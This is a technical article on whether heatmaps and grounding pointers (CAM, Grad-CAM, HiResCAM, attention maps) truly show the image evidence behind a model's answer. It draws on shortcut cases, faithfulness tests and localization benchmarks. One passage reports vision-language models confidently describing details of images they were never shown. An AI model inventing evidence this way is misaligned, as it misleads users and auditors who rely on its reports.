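# Can training for visual grounding give auditors reliable pointers to the evidence a model used?

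## What a pointer to evidence is and what an auditor needs from it

Visual grounding is the linking of words to the parts of an image they refer to. A grounded model can draw a box around "the cup on the left" or mark the patch of an X-ray that a diagnosis refers to. Researchers value this both as a skill and as a way to inspect models, because if a model could mark the evidence behind each answer, people could check whether it answers for good reasons. Many networks learn to mark locations without being taught to, and developers now also train models to do so deliberately. Auditors still need to establish whether they can trust these marks.

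PASCAL VOC was for years a standard computer vision test in which classifiers must recognise twenty kinds of object in photographs, including horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used it to compare a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that feeds statistics about local edge patterns to a linear model. The two classifiers scored almost the same on horses, with 81.6 for the network and 80.5 for the older design out of a possible 100.

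The researchers then computed heatmaps, which are grids of scores laid over an image, with high scores where a method locates the evidence. Their method works backwards through the computation, dividing the classifier's score for "horse" among the pixels. The network's high scores fell on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's fell mostly on a small source tag in the lower left corner that credited the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag. The collection came from the photo site Flickr, where, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), horse pictures very often had a copyright mark.

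Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the suspicion by editing images. The classifier no longer detected a horse when they cut the tag out of a horse photograph, but it did detect one when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow. Removing the tag did not affect the neural network. The flaw had been in a public benchmark for almost a decade.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in training but isn't the proper evidence for it. Models that rely on shortcuts are also called "Clever Hans" models, after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the faces of the people asking (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024). Larger training sets have not solved the problem. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found that CLIP, a model that learns from pictures paired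 with text, matched photographs of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. When they put a logo on every picture, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. A similar model for medical images treated X-rays of COVID patients as similar because of text printed on them.

An auditor could not have caught the horse classifier's fault from its test score, because the test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures and the tag worked there too. A pointer to the lower left corner instead of the horse would have revealed the fault, provided that it correctly showed what the classifier used and that somebody looked at it and saw the problem. A heatmap method that always highlighted the horse would have looked better but hidden the fault.

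### Where the pointers come from

A convolutional network, long the usual image classifier, runs the same small feature detectors at every position in the picture, so each layer produces a grid of responses. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes this output as a cube in which two axes give the position in the image, the third gives the detector, and each cell holds how strongly that detector responds at that position. Later layers respond to larger patterns on coarser grids. ResNet-50, a common classifier, reduces a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels to a final grid of 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 detectors at each. It then averages each detector's responses over the 49 positions and computes a score for every class from these averages.

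Position information is therefore kept until the last step, although the training labels don't include it. A class activation map (CAM) uses this information to show where the evidence for one class lies. It is a heatmap made by multiplying each of those last feature grids by its weight for that class and adding up the results.

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) describes the template most VLMs share, which consists of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a vector. The connector then converts these vectors into a sequence of visual tokens that the language model can take in, each standing for one patch.

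Anyone who wants to read a location off a visual token needs to know how much of the image it covers. In Qwen3.8, a recent model in Alibaba's Qwen family, the encoder works on patches of 16 by 16 pixels and merges each two-by-two block of patches, so one visual token covers 32 by 32 pixels and keeps a row and column number, as *ResVision* (2026) describes. The earlier Qwen3-VL merges patches in the same way, and *VTCBench* (2025) calculates that an image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 784 tokens, a grid of 28 by 28. These tokens go into the language model's context alongside the words of the question.

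Inside the language model, attention heads do the reading. A head lets one token gather information from others. The reading token $i$ has a query vector $q_i$, and every token $j$ that it may read from has a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The head's weight on token $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights add up to one, and the head passes on the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Now take the token from which the model is about to produce its answer, pick out its weights on the 784 visual tokens, and lay them out as a 28 by 28 grid. That is a heatmap too.

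An attention weight measures how much a head reads from a patch, not how much that reading affects the answer, and a model has hundreds of heads that can attend to different patches. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the encoder may already have mixed information between patches before the language model receives the visual tokens, so a token over a horse's ear may carry information about the rider. This mixing does not seem to erase location. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that overwriting the tokens over an object with an average vector impaired three models' ability to name the object and, to a greater extent, to locate it. This suggests that most of the information the models need stays in the tokens over the object.

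A pointer is a signal that marks an image region as the evidence for an output. Examples are a heatmap, the focus of an attention head, a box the model draws and a coordinate it writes. An internal pointer is read from the model's activations or attention rather than from the text it writes. Pointers also differ in how the model was trained. Under weak supervision, a model learns from labels or captions for whole images, without locations, while under grounding supervision it learns from locations such as boxes, points or masks. A model has emergent grounding if it becomes able to locate things without grounding supervision.

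### Landing in the right place and telling the truth

The literature uses "grounding" in two senses. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit use it to mean the ability to find the region that matches a description. Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (visual question answering), use it to mean reliance, where a well-grounded system bases its answer on the relevant parts of the image. A model that can find a horse in an image does not necessarily use the horse to answer a question. It is therefore safer to use "grounding" only for linking a word or an answer to part of the image, and to treat reliance as something still to be shown.

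*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) makes the same distinction for explanations of language models. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. Applied to images, a pointer is plausible when it marks where a person would expect the evidence to be, and faithful when it marks what the output depended on. These two properties give four cases for the horse photograph.

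| | The answer depends on the marked region | The answer does not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Pointer on the horse** | Plausible and faithful. The auditor trusts the classifier, rightly. | Plausible only. The auditor trusts the classifier, wrongly. |
| **Pointer on the source tag** | Faithful only. The auditor finds a real fault. | Neither. The auditor chases a fault that is not there. |

Both cases in the right-hand column mislead, but the pointer to the horse is worse because it gives the auditor no reason to check. A false alarm about the tag wastes some time, but the auditor can settle it by cutting the tag out of a few pictures. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning.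 They argue that inspecting the explanation more closely doesn't help, because a person who could tell by eye whether it was faithful would already understand the model and not need an explanation.

This error can easily occur with current models. Lan and colleagues showed several open VLMs pictures that all contained a named object and asked whether the object was there. They then blacked out the object's pixels and asked again. Qwen3-VL-8B said yes for 99% of the original pictures and 94% of the blacked-out ones. A box around the object would have been correctly placed, but most of the answers would have been the same without the pixels inside it.

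That figure is somewhat too high, because a black shape keeps the object's outline. The share fell to 84% when the researchers blacked out the whole rectangle around the object, and to 34% when they replaced the object with an unrelated one. Other models depended more on the object. Molmo-7B dropped from 94% to 67% when only the object's pixels were blacked out. The models' preference for "yes" over "no" also weakened in cases where the answer didn't change. Dependence is therefore a matter of degree, and Jacovi and Goldberg likewise want faithfulness to be graded instead of passed or failed.

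A model can even cite visual evidence when it has been given no image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models questions about pictures without supplying the pictures. On average, the models confidently described visual details, such as the characters on a licence plate, more than 60% of the time.

### Two road signs

An answer can "depend on" a region in two senses. Write $f(x)$ for the model's answer to image $x$, and let $R$ be the region a pointer marks. $R$ is *necessary* if masking only $R$ changes the model's answer from $f(x)$. It is *sufficient* if the model still answers $f(x)$ when everything except $R$ is masked. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, define both for image classifiers and add the condition that no smaller part of the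 region meets the definition.

Suppose a photograph shows a road with identical speed limit signs on either side, both reading 50. A VLM asked for the speed limit answers 50, and its pointer marks the left sign. If an auditor masks that sign, the model still answers 50, using the right sign. Each sign is sufficient for the answer but not necessary. An auditor who runs only this test will conclude that the pointer was false, even though the model may well have read the left sign.

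Philosophers call this overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) illustrates it with two children who throw rocks at the same bottle at the same moment, and argues that tests which remove one cause at a time systematically miss such redundant causes in neural networks. The remedy is to remove sets of causes together, and here removing both signs does change the answer. But this test cannot show whether the model read both signs, or read only the left one and would have read the other if the left one had been missing.

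If the question is instead whether the two signs show the same limit, each sign is necessary and neither is sufficient. Similarly, if the horse classifier needed both the horse and the tag, masking the horse would change its answer. A pointer to the horse alone would therefore pass a test of necessity despite leaving out the tag. Showing the classifier only the horse would reveal the omission, because its answer would change without the tag.

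Sufficiency also has a weakness: a region that reproduces the model's label may be very different from what the model used on the whole image. Kelly and Chockler found that, across three classifiers, about 4% of an image's pixels were enough on average to reproduce the original label. But for one photograph of a washbasin, the sufficient pixels reproduced the label with a confidence of only 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the full image. In another photograph, a small set of pixels was classified as "ladybug", and adding a few more pixels from the same photograph changed the label to a young newt.

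Reich and colleagues therefore count a question as well grounded only if the system keeps its answer when given just the relevant objects and changes it when given just the irrelevant ones. On a large set of questions about everyday photographs, the systems they tested met this standard for 23% to 36% of questions. The most accurate system answered 71% of questions correctly but met the standard for only 26%, while the best grounded system answered only 57% correctly. These systems predate today's VLMs, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models, but they show that a system's accuracy doesn't indicate whether it relies on the relevant objects. The measure also has the road sign problem. If the question is about the colour of one footballer's jersey and a teammate is in the picture, the "irrelevant" objects still contain the answer.

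### What an auditor has to ask

Anyone auditing a model by its pointers needs to ask whether the pointers mark the right things, whether the model's answers depend on what is marked, and whether the pointers help a person find faults.

Location, dependence and usefulness need different evidence. To test location, researchers compare the pointer with a region that people have drawn, often using intersection over union (IoU), the area where the two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. IoU runs from 0 to 1. Testing dependence requires intervening on the image or the model. For example, a deletion test removes the marked region and checks whether the answer changes. Testing usefulness requires giving people the pointers and counting the problems they catch.

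An explanation that helps people use a model is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to distrust the model and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

People can also miss evidence that a heatmap shows, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did. Their neural network, which used the right parts of the image to recognise horses, recognised aeroplanes partly by the strips of padding that software had added at the edges of the pictures to make them square. The researchers inspected heatmaps for all twenty classes by eye and missed this. They found it only when they used a program to sort the heatmaps into groups.

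## How a classifier trained only on labels comes to locate objects

A class activation map needs no extra training and no extra labels, only a rearrangement of a sum that the classifier already computes. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced it for convolutional networks that end by averaging each feature grid. Write $f_k(x,y)$ for the response of detector $k$ at position $(x,y)$ on the last grid, $n$ for the number of positions, and $w_k$ for the weight that connects detector $k$ to the class in question. The score for that class is

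$$S = \sum_k w_k \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y) \right)$$

The order of the two sums makes no difference to the result, so the sum over detectors can go inside:

$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{x,y} M(x,y), \qquad M(x,y) = \sum_k w_k f_k(x,y)$$

$M$ is the class activation map, and its average over the grid is $S$. Zhou and colleagues use sums instead of averages, which only changes the scale, and they leave out the constant that classifiers usually add to each score.

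Suppose the grid has four positions and there are two detectors, with weights 2 and −1:

$$f_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad f_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad M = 2f_1 - f_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & -2 \\ 4 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The detectors' average responses are 1.5 and 1, so the classifier computes a score of 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1 = 2. The four values of $M$ also average to 2. The left half of the photograph raised the score and the right half lowered it. The top left corner raised it the most. Stretching the grid to the size of the photograph gives the heatmap.

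Each class has its own weights, so the same photograph gives a different map for each class. Zhou and colleagues found that, for a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" had high values over the round upper part, while the map for "palace" had high values over the flat lower part.

### Why labels are enough

The algebra shows how to split the score by position, but not why the high values should fall on the object. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) describes such a network as a classifier of patches. The network scores every patch of the picture in the same way and averages the scores. Training compares only the average with the label, so it uses no information about which patches show the horse.

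A classifier trained only on labels can learn to locate objects because it uses the same detectors and weights at every position and in every picture. A positive weight on grass would raise the "horse" score for horses in a field, but also for cows in a field, and training would penalise that. Training would not penalise a weight on manes and hooves in this way. After many pictures, the large positive weights belong to patterns that are common in horse pictures and rare elsewhere. Most of these patterns are on the horse, so $M$ is high there. But the same process can also give a large weight to a source tag that appears mainly on horse pictures.

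The regions the map marks therefore depend on what separates the classes. When Zhou and colleagues applied their network to photographs of people doing things, the maps marked the toothbrush for "brushing teeth" and the chainsaw for "cutting trees", rather than the people.

Averaging each detector's responses also helps the network locate objects. An average counts every part of the object that the detector responds to, whereas a maximum counts only the part with the strongest response. Zhou and colleagues trained GoogLeNet both ways. The two versions classified about equally well, but the averaging version had a localization error of 43.0%, against 45.3% for the other. Using a finer grid seems to have helped more. The original GoogLeNet, which ends in a 7 by 7 grid, had an error of 49.3%. The researchers had removed some of its last layers to get a 14 by 14 grid for their two versions.

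These figures come from the ImageNet challenge, in which a system has to name and box the main object in photographs from 1,000 classes. It gets five guesses, and a guess counts if the class is right and the box overlaps the true one with an IoU of at least 0.5. To get a box from a map, Zhou and colleagues kept the positions above 20% of the map's highest value, took the largest connected region and drew the tightest box around it. Their error on the challenge's test set was 37.1%, close to the 34.2% of AlexNet, which was trained with boxes.

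The comparison somewhat overstates how well the method does. To reach 37.1%, the researchers used their five guesses on tight and loose boxes for the three most likely classes, because this had helped on other pictures. With one box per class, the error was 42.9%. AlexNet was also an older and weaker network. GoogLeNet trained with boxes had an error of 26.7%, so location labels lowered the error by between 10 and 16 points.

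Even so, a network trained without any boxes located objects far more often than chance. On CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, its boxes reached an IoU of 0.5 for 41.0% of the birds, compared with 5.5% by chance. Cropping the photographs to these boxes raised the accuracy of species recognition from 63.0% to 67.8%, while cropping to boxes drawn by people raised it to 70.5%.

### Heads, tree trunks and thresholds

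The most common complaint about these maps is that they cover only the most distinctive part of the object. Xie, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Open-World Weakly-Supervised Object Localization*, show a photograph of a hummingbird that the classifier labels correctly, but the map marks only the head.

Maps can also include background that usually appears with the class. *Background-aware Classification Activation Map for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Zhu, She and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a woodpecker on a tree. The trunk helps identify a woodpecker, so it scores higher than the bird's tail, and any threshold low enough to include the tail also includes the trunk. *Combinational Class Activation Maps for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2019) mentions woods behind birds and ocean around ships.

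The box also depends on the threshold. In the two-by-two example the highest value is 8, so a threshold of 20% keeps both cells on the left, while a threshold of 60% keeps only the top-left cell. The best threshold differs a lot between networks. *CAM Back Again* (Yasuki and Taki, 2024) reports average best thresholds of 45, 28.5 and 4.1, on a scale from 0 to 100, for three recent network designs tested on bird photographs.

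Yasuki and Taki give two causes for maps that cover only part of an object, both taken from earlier work by Bae, Noh and Kim. One is that averaging favours large weights on small regions. Suppose one detector responds to a bird's head with a strength of 5 at one of 49 positions, and another responds to plumage with the same strength at 20 other positions. Their averages are about 0.1 and 2.0, so the head's weight must be 20 times as large for the head to add as much to the score as the plumage. With weights of 20 and 1, the map has a value of 100 on the head and 5 on the plumage. A threshold of 20% then discards the plumage, although it supplied half of the score. An auditor who looked only at the box would wrongly conclude that the classifier had used just the head.

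The other cause is negative weights. A detector with a negative weight lowers the score for the class, so ideally it would not respond to the object, but such detectors often respond to parts of the object that do little to identify it. In Yasuki and Taki's example, these parts are a bird's belly and feet, and both are missing from the map.

Some newer networks largely avoid the problem. Yasuki and Taki used RepLKNet, a convolutional network whose detectors each take in a much larger area, and their plain class activation maps gave a correct box for 91.0% of the birds in CUB. Choe and colleagues had reached 73.2% with ResNet-50. Yasuki and Taki attribute the gain to the feature grids, many of which respond to the whole bird, so uneven weights distort the map less. Large detectors cannot be the whole explanation, because SLaK has even larger ones and its maps covered only parts of the object.

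The result is also sensitive to pretraining. RepLKNet boxed 85% to 87% of the birds correctly when it was pretrained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but the same design boxed only 68% when it was pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. Label-only training does not reward accurate localization, so a change that leaves classification intact can still make the maps worse.

### Training a classifier to cover the whole object

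Many researchers have tried to correct these errors without using location labels, in a field called weakly supervised object localization. One group of methods hides parts of the picture. Hide-and-Seek (Singh and Lee, 2017) divides each training picture into a grid and blanks out random squares, while keeping the label the same. When the head happens to be hidden, the network can recognise the bird only from what remains, so training encourages it to give weight to the wings and tail. In a later method, ACoL, one branch of the network finds its own highest-scoring region and erases it from the feature grid, and a second branch has to classify the picture from the rest. Zhu and colleagues point out that hiding parts of the object also encourages the network to use the background as evidence. For example, when the woodpecker's head is hidden, the tree trunk may be the best remaining clue to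 the label.

Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars (2021), in *MinMaxCAM*, compare pictures of the same class with one another. Their training repeats the following steps:

1. Train the network to classify in the ordinary way, on batches that contain five pictures from each of several classes.
2. Freeze the feature detectors. Compute the class activation map of each picture, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and multiply the picture by it, so that low-scoring areas go dark.
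3. Pass the darkened pictures through the frozen detectors and calculate two penalties. One is the average squared distance between the features of the five pictures in a class. The other is the squared distance between the features of each darkened picture and those of its original.
4. Adjust the final weights $w_k$, and nothing else, to reduce both penalties.

The first penalty shrinks the map towards whatever the five pictures have in common, because different backgrounds make their features less similar. On its own, it might leave only a small part of the object. The second penalty counteracts this, because a darkened picture resembles its original only if the map has kept most of what matters. The method assumes that backgrounds vary within a class. If all five pictures show a woodpecker on a tree trunk, the map may keep the trunk as well as the bird.

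Zhu and colleagues diagnose the problem differently. Every training picture contains an object, so the network has no examples of pure background from which to learn to recognise it. In their method, the network estimates which positions belong to the object and which to the background, then averages the features of each group separately. The background average stands in for a picture with no object. An object classifier learns to give this average a low score, while a second classifier learns to recognise it as background. On a new picture, the method applies both classifiers at every position and uses the two scores to decide what belongs to the object, so it needs no threshold.

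### Plain maps under equal tuning

By 2019, the best reported accuracy for naming birds in CUB and drawing boxes around them had risen from 49.4% with plain class activation maps to 62.3%, and the equivalent figure on ImageNet had risen from 43.6% to 48.7%. Choe and colleagues doubted these gains, partly because they argued that the task has no general solution without some location labels.

They imagine a method with perfect statistical knowledge. For every kind of patch, it knows the probability that a picture containing that patch has the label "duck", and it uses this probability as the patch's score. Suppose that half of all patches showing webbed feet come from duck pictures, because geese and gulls have webbed feet too, and that 70% of water patches come from duck pictures. The method then scores water at 0.7 and feet at 0.5. Any threshold that keeps the feet also keeps the water.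 Choe and colleagues prove that a threshold can separate object from background only if every kind of object patch predicts the label at least as well as every kind of background patch. By Bayes' rule, the condition for feet and water is

$$\frac{p(\text{duck} \mid \text{feet})}{p(\text{duck} \mid \text{water})} = \frac{p(\text{feet} \mid \text{duck})}{p(\text{water} \mid \text{duck})} \cdot \frac{p(\text{water})}{p(\text{feet})} \geq 1$$

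The formula suggests that developers can solve the problem by collecting more duck pictures in which the feet are visible, or more pictures of water without ducks. Better training on the same pictures would not help, because the method in the argument already uses all the information the labels provide about each patch. However, the proof assumes that a method scores patches by how well they predict the label. A method with outside knowledge, such as the fact that objects tend to have closed outlines, could still tell a duck from a pond.

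Choe and colleagues argue that earlier methods had used location labels without counting them as supervision. Researchers had chosen each new method's settings, such as how much of a picture to hide, by looking at example boxes or checking scores on the test set. Most had also used a fixed threshold, which favours methods that produce flatter maps even if their best possible boxes are no better. The usual score gave credit only when the class was also right, so a better classifier could score higher without locating objects any better.

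To remove these differences, they tuned every method on the same small set of pictures with known object locations, trying 30 random draws of settings for each. They tested each method on three networks and three collections of pictures, and scored its maps at the best threshold. The table gives averages over all nine combinations.

| Method | Average location score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Plain class activation map | 63.8 |
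| Hide-and-Seek (blanks out random squares) | 64.0 |
| CutMix (pastes in patches from other pictures) | 63.9 |
| ADL (drops the strongest features at random) | 63.7 |
| ACoL (erases the top region for a second branch) | 62.9 |
| SPG (trains on object masks it generates itself) | 62.7 |
| A blob at the centre of every picture | 52.3 |
| A network trained directly on the tuning pictures | 75.7 |

No later method improved on the plain map by more than 0.2 points. The last row is more damaging because it shows that the few pictures labelled with object locations, at most ten per class, were more useful for training than for choosing settings. The centred blob shows how much of the score comes from photographers' habit of centring the object. On CUB, 66% of the random draws of settings gave maps that scored below the blob.

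The researchers later decided that their comparison had been too generous, because it scored each method at the point in training when it located objects best. These early peaks turned out to be mostly noise. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison at the end of training, with a stricter measure for boxes. The plain map averaged 64.5, and all five later methods scored lower.

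Some methods published since then do better. Wang and colleagues tuned MinMaxCAM on the same kind of pictures with marked object locations and compared it with the plain map's scores from Choe and colleagues. They report gains of 1.9 to 12.8 points with VGG16 and ResNet-50, the largest on birds. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) adds a second output branch to the classifier and reports that this consistently improves how well class activation maps locate objects on ImageNet and OpenImages, a collection with outlined objects.

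Cai (2025), in *Region-CAM*, writes that the maps still often miss part of the object and fail to follow its edges. The paper's proposed method correctly names and boxes 51.7% of ImageNet's test objects. Five years earlier, Choe and colleagues had reached 51.8% with plain maps from a well-tuned ResNet-50. The two figures may come from different networks, but they don't suggest much progress.

The largest improvements now come from models that learned about objects in other training. *TriLite* (2026) builds on DINOv2, which Meta trained on a very large set of unlabeled pictures, and beats the previous best method on ImageNet by 2.9 points when given the correct class. *Pro2SAM* (2025) uses SAM, a model trained to outline objects. This fits the argument about ducks and water, because these methods avoid the problem by adding knowledge that the labels don't contain. But the resulting outline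 also depends less on the classifier that an auditor wants to inspect.

Tuning also remains a problem. In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) tracked a classifier as it trained on CUB. Its location accuracy peaked early and then fell, while its classification accuracy kept rising. A developer without location labels would keep the version that classifies best and set the threshold automatically. Doing this considerably lowered location accuracy for the methods they tested. They also found recent work that still used test pictures for tuning. Published results differ in another way, according to *TeD-Loc* (2025), because one version of a competing method needs the true class of each test picture before it can draw a map.

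### A better box or a better record

All these comparisons reward plausible maps. This suits someone who wants bounding boxes, but it can penalise a faithful map. If a classifier recognises ducks partly by the water, a faithful map highlights the water, and the location score counts that as an error. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this conflict, writing that background cues can make a classifier more accurate and easier to interpret, even though they spoil its maps for localization.

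In an experiment by Yasuki and Taki, the map that located birds more accurately contained no information about why the network had chosen one species over another. They replaced the class activation map with the first principal component of RepLKNet's feature grids, which is the main pattern of variation across all of them. This calculation doesn't use the class weights, so it gives the same map whichever class the network chooses. It boxed 93.6% of the birds correctly, compared with 91.0% for the class activation map.

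Some remedies carry more risk than others. Hide-and-Seek and MinMaxCAM change the classifier, and the formula for $M$ still splits the new classifier's score exactly. If the map now covers the wings, it does so because the wings now contribute to the score. The map is as good a record of the new classifier as the earlier map was of the old one, though the new classifier may also have learned to use more of the background.

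Training on locations can work in a similar way. In *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used boxes to train a filter added to the feature grid, but kept the heatmap out of the training objective. They made the classifier's heatmaps with Grad-CAM, a variant of the class activation map. On CUB, the heatmaps' location score rose from 58.4 to 71.5, and classification accuracy hardly changed. Most of the gain remained when the classifier bypassed the filter, so the boxes had mainly changed the features. When the researchers trained a class activation map directly to match the boxes, the location score reached 76.9, but classification accuracy fell by about one point. A high score also means less in that case, because the network was trained on almost the same kind of map that the test measures.

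The risk is greatest when a method leaves the classifier alone and corrects only its map. Yang and colleagues observed that the maps of the least likely classes tend to be high on the background, so they subtract the maps of the ten least likely classes from the map of the likeliest one. Suppose that in the two-by-two example the top left cell shows a tree trunk and the bottom left cell a woodpecker, and that subtracting a single unlikely class is enough. Its map has the value 6 on the trunk and 0 elsewhere:

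$$\begin{pmatrix} 8 & -2 \\ 4 & -2 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ 4 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The corrected map now has its highest value on the bird, and a box drawn there would be correct. But the map averages 0.5, while the classifier's score for "woodpecker" is still 2, and the trunk still contributes twice as much to that score as the bird does.

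## When a class activation map misreports what the classifier used

A class activation map for "locomotive" that highlights the rails locates the train badly, but it may still correctly show what the classifier used. For this reason, Draelos and Carin (2020) argue in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that nobody should judge an explanation by how well it overlaps the object.

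A map can also mark places that added nothing to the score, and the map's arithmetic alone can cause this. The plain class activation map avoids this error on the feature grid because its values average to the class score. But this map works only for networks that average each feature grid and then apply one weight per detector. VGG, another common family of classifiers, passes its last feature grids through several fully connected layers, which have separate weights for each position. VGG therefore has no single weight $w_k$ for each detector, so the class activation map formula doesn't apply.

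### Replacing the missing weight with a gradient

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, fill the gap with gradients. The gradient of a class score with respect to one activation is the rate at which the score changes when that activation rises slightly. Grad-CAM averages these gradients over all $n$ positions of a feature grid and uses the average as the detector's weight:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{x,y} \frac{\partial S}{\partial f_k(x,y)}, \qquad G(x,y) = \max\left(0, \; \sum_k \alpha_k f_k(x,y)\right)$$

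The maximum sets negative values to zero, because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to show only evidence for the class. A map with the values 8, 4, −2 and −2 becomes 8, 4, 0 and 0, so the viewer can't see that half of the picture counted against the label.

If the network does end in averaging followed by one layer of weights, as ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets do, the gradient is $w_k/n$ at every position. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over positions, which leaves it at $w_k/n$, so Grad-CAM on the last feature grid is the class activation map divided by $n$, with the negative values removed. Display software rescales the map, so the division has no visible effect.

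Grad-CAM became popular because it needs no retraining and works for any output that has a gradient, including a word in a caption or an answer to a question. Selvaraju and colleagues asked one model what colour a fire hydrant was. Grad-CAM highlighted the hydrant's red lower part for the answer "red" and its yellow cap for "yellow".

"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" also tests whether heatmaps show what the classifier used. It masks patches of 2,510 photographs, ranks the patches by how much masking each one changes the classifier's score, and compares that ranking with the heatmap's. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for the older class activation map. Grad-CAM did better, but its rankings still differed a lot from those measured by masking.

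### How averaging lights up the wrong place

Suppose a feature grid has two positions and one detector, which responds with a strength of 1 at both. The network's last layer has a weight of 4 for the left position and 0 for the right.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 4 | 0 |
| True contribution to the score | 4 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM (average gradient of 2, times activation) | 2 | 2 |

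The score is 4, and all of it comes from the left. Grad-CAM shows both positions as equally important.

The error can be worse. If the detector responds with a strength of 3 on the right, the true contributions are still 4 on the left and 0 on the right, but Grad-CAM shows 2 and 6, so the map is brightest on the side that added nothing to the score. If the activations are instead both 1 and the gradients are 4 and −2, the right side lowered the score, but Grad-CAM shows 1 on both sides, so evidence against the class appears as evidence for it.

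Grad-CAM averages each detector's gradients over the picture, which treats the detector as equally relevant everywhere. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) analyses the resulting error. It treats a map's weights as a prediction of how the score would respond to small changes in the activations, and shows that the prediction's error is at most proportional to the distance between the weights and the true gradients. It also proves that Grad-CAM's averaged weights are never closer to the gradients than the best weights built from a single spatial pattern, and are equally close only when that best pattern is flat. The difference matters most for small objects such as tumours, where the gradient is large in a few cells and averaging spreads it over the background.

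### Multiplying before averaging

Draelos and Carin remove the averaging step. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the detectors:

$$H(x,y) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S}{\partial f_k(x,y)} \, f_k(x,y)$$

This gives the true contributions in all three versions of the two-position example, 4 and 0 in the first two and 4 and −2 in the third.

They prove that this always holds for a convolutional network that ends in one fully connected layer, if HiResCAM uses the last feature grid. The score of such a network is

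$$S = \sum_{x,y} \sum_k w_k(x,y) \, f_k(x,y) + b$$

where $b$ is a constant. The gradient at each position is the weight $w_k(x,y)$, so HiResCAM shows the terms of the sum that the network itself computes, grouped by position.

| How the network ends | Grad-CAM on the last grid | HiResCAM on the last grid |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging, then one layer of weights | Exact, apart from scale and removed negatives | Exact, apart from scale |
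| One fully connected layer, no averaging | Can mark unused places | Exact |
| Several fully connected layers | Can mark unused places | No guarantee |

The guarantee also lapses when HiResCAM uses an earlier feature grid. In both cases, other calculations stand between the activations and the score, and a gradient describes only what a small change would do. Consider a network that computes

$$S = 1 - \max(0, \; 1 - a_1 - a_2)$$

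from the activations $a_1$ and $a_2$ at two positions. The score is 0 if both activations are 0, and 1 if either or both are 1. This is the photograph with two identical speed limit signs again. When both activations are 1, a small change in either has no effect, so both gradients are 0. HiResCAM and Grad-CAM then show an empty map, although the score came entirely from those two positions.

Draelos and Carin also compared the methods on trained networks. They changed a ResNet and a DenseNet to end in one fully connected layer without averaging, then measured how far each map was from the true contributions. HiResCAM's distance was zero for all twenty classes in PASCAL VOC, but this follows from the proof and isn't separate evidence for the method. Grad-CAM's distance ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, which shows that its averaging distorts maps for real classifiers as well as for invented examples.

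In one photograph, Grad-CAM suggested that the network had recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, but HiResCAM showed that it had also used other parts of the picture. An auditor who saw only the Grad-CAM map would have had no reason to look further. Grad-CAM can also highlight areas the model didn't use. On chest scans, it suggested that a model had detected lung abnormalities from the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM marked the lungs.

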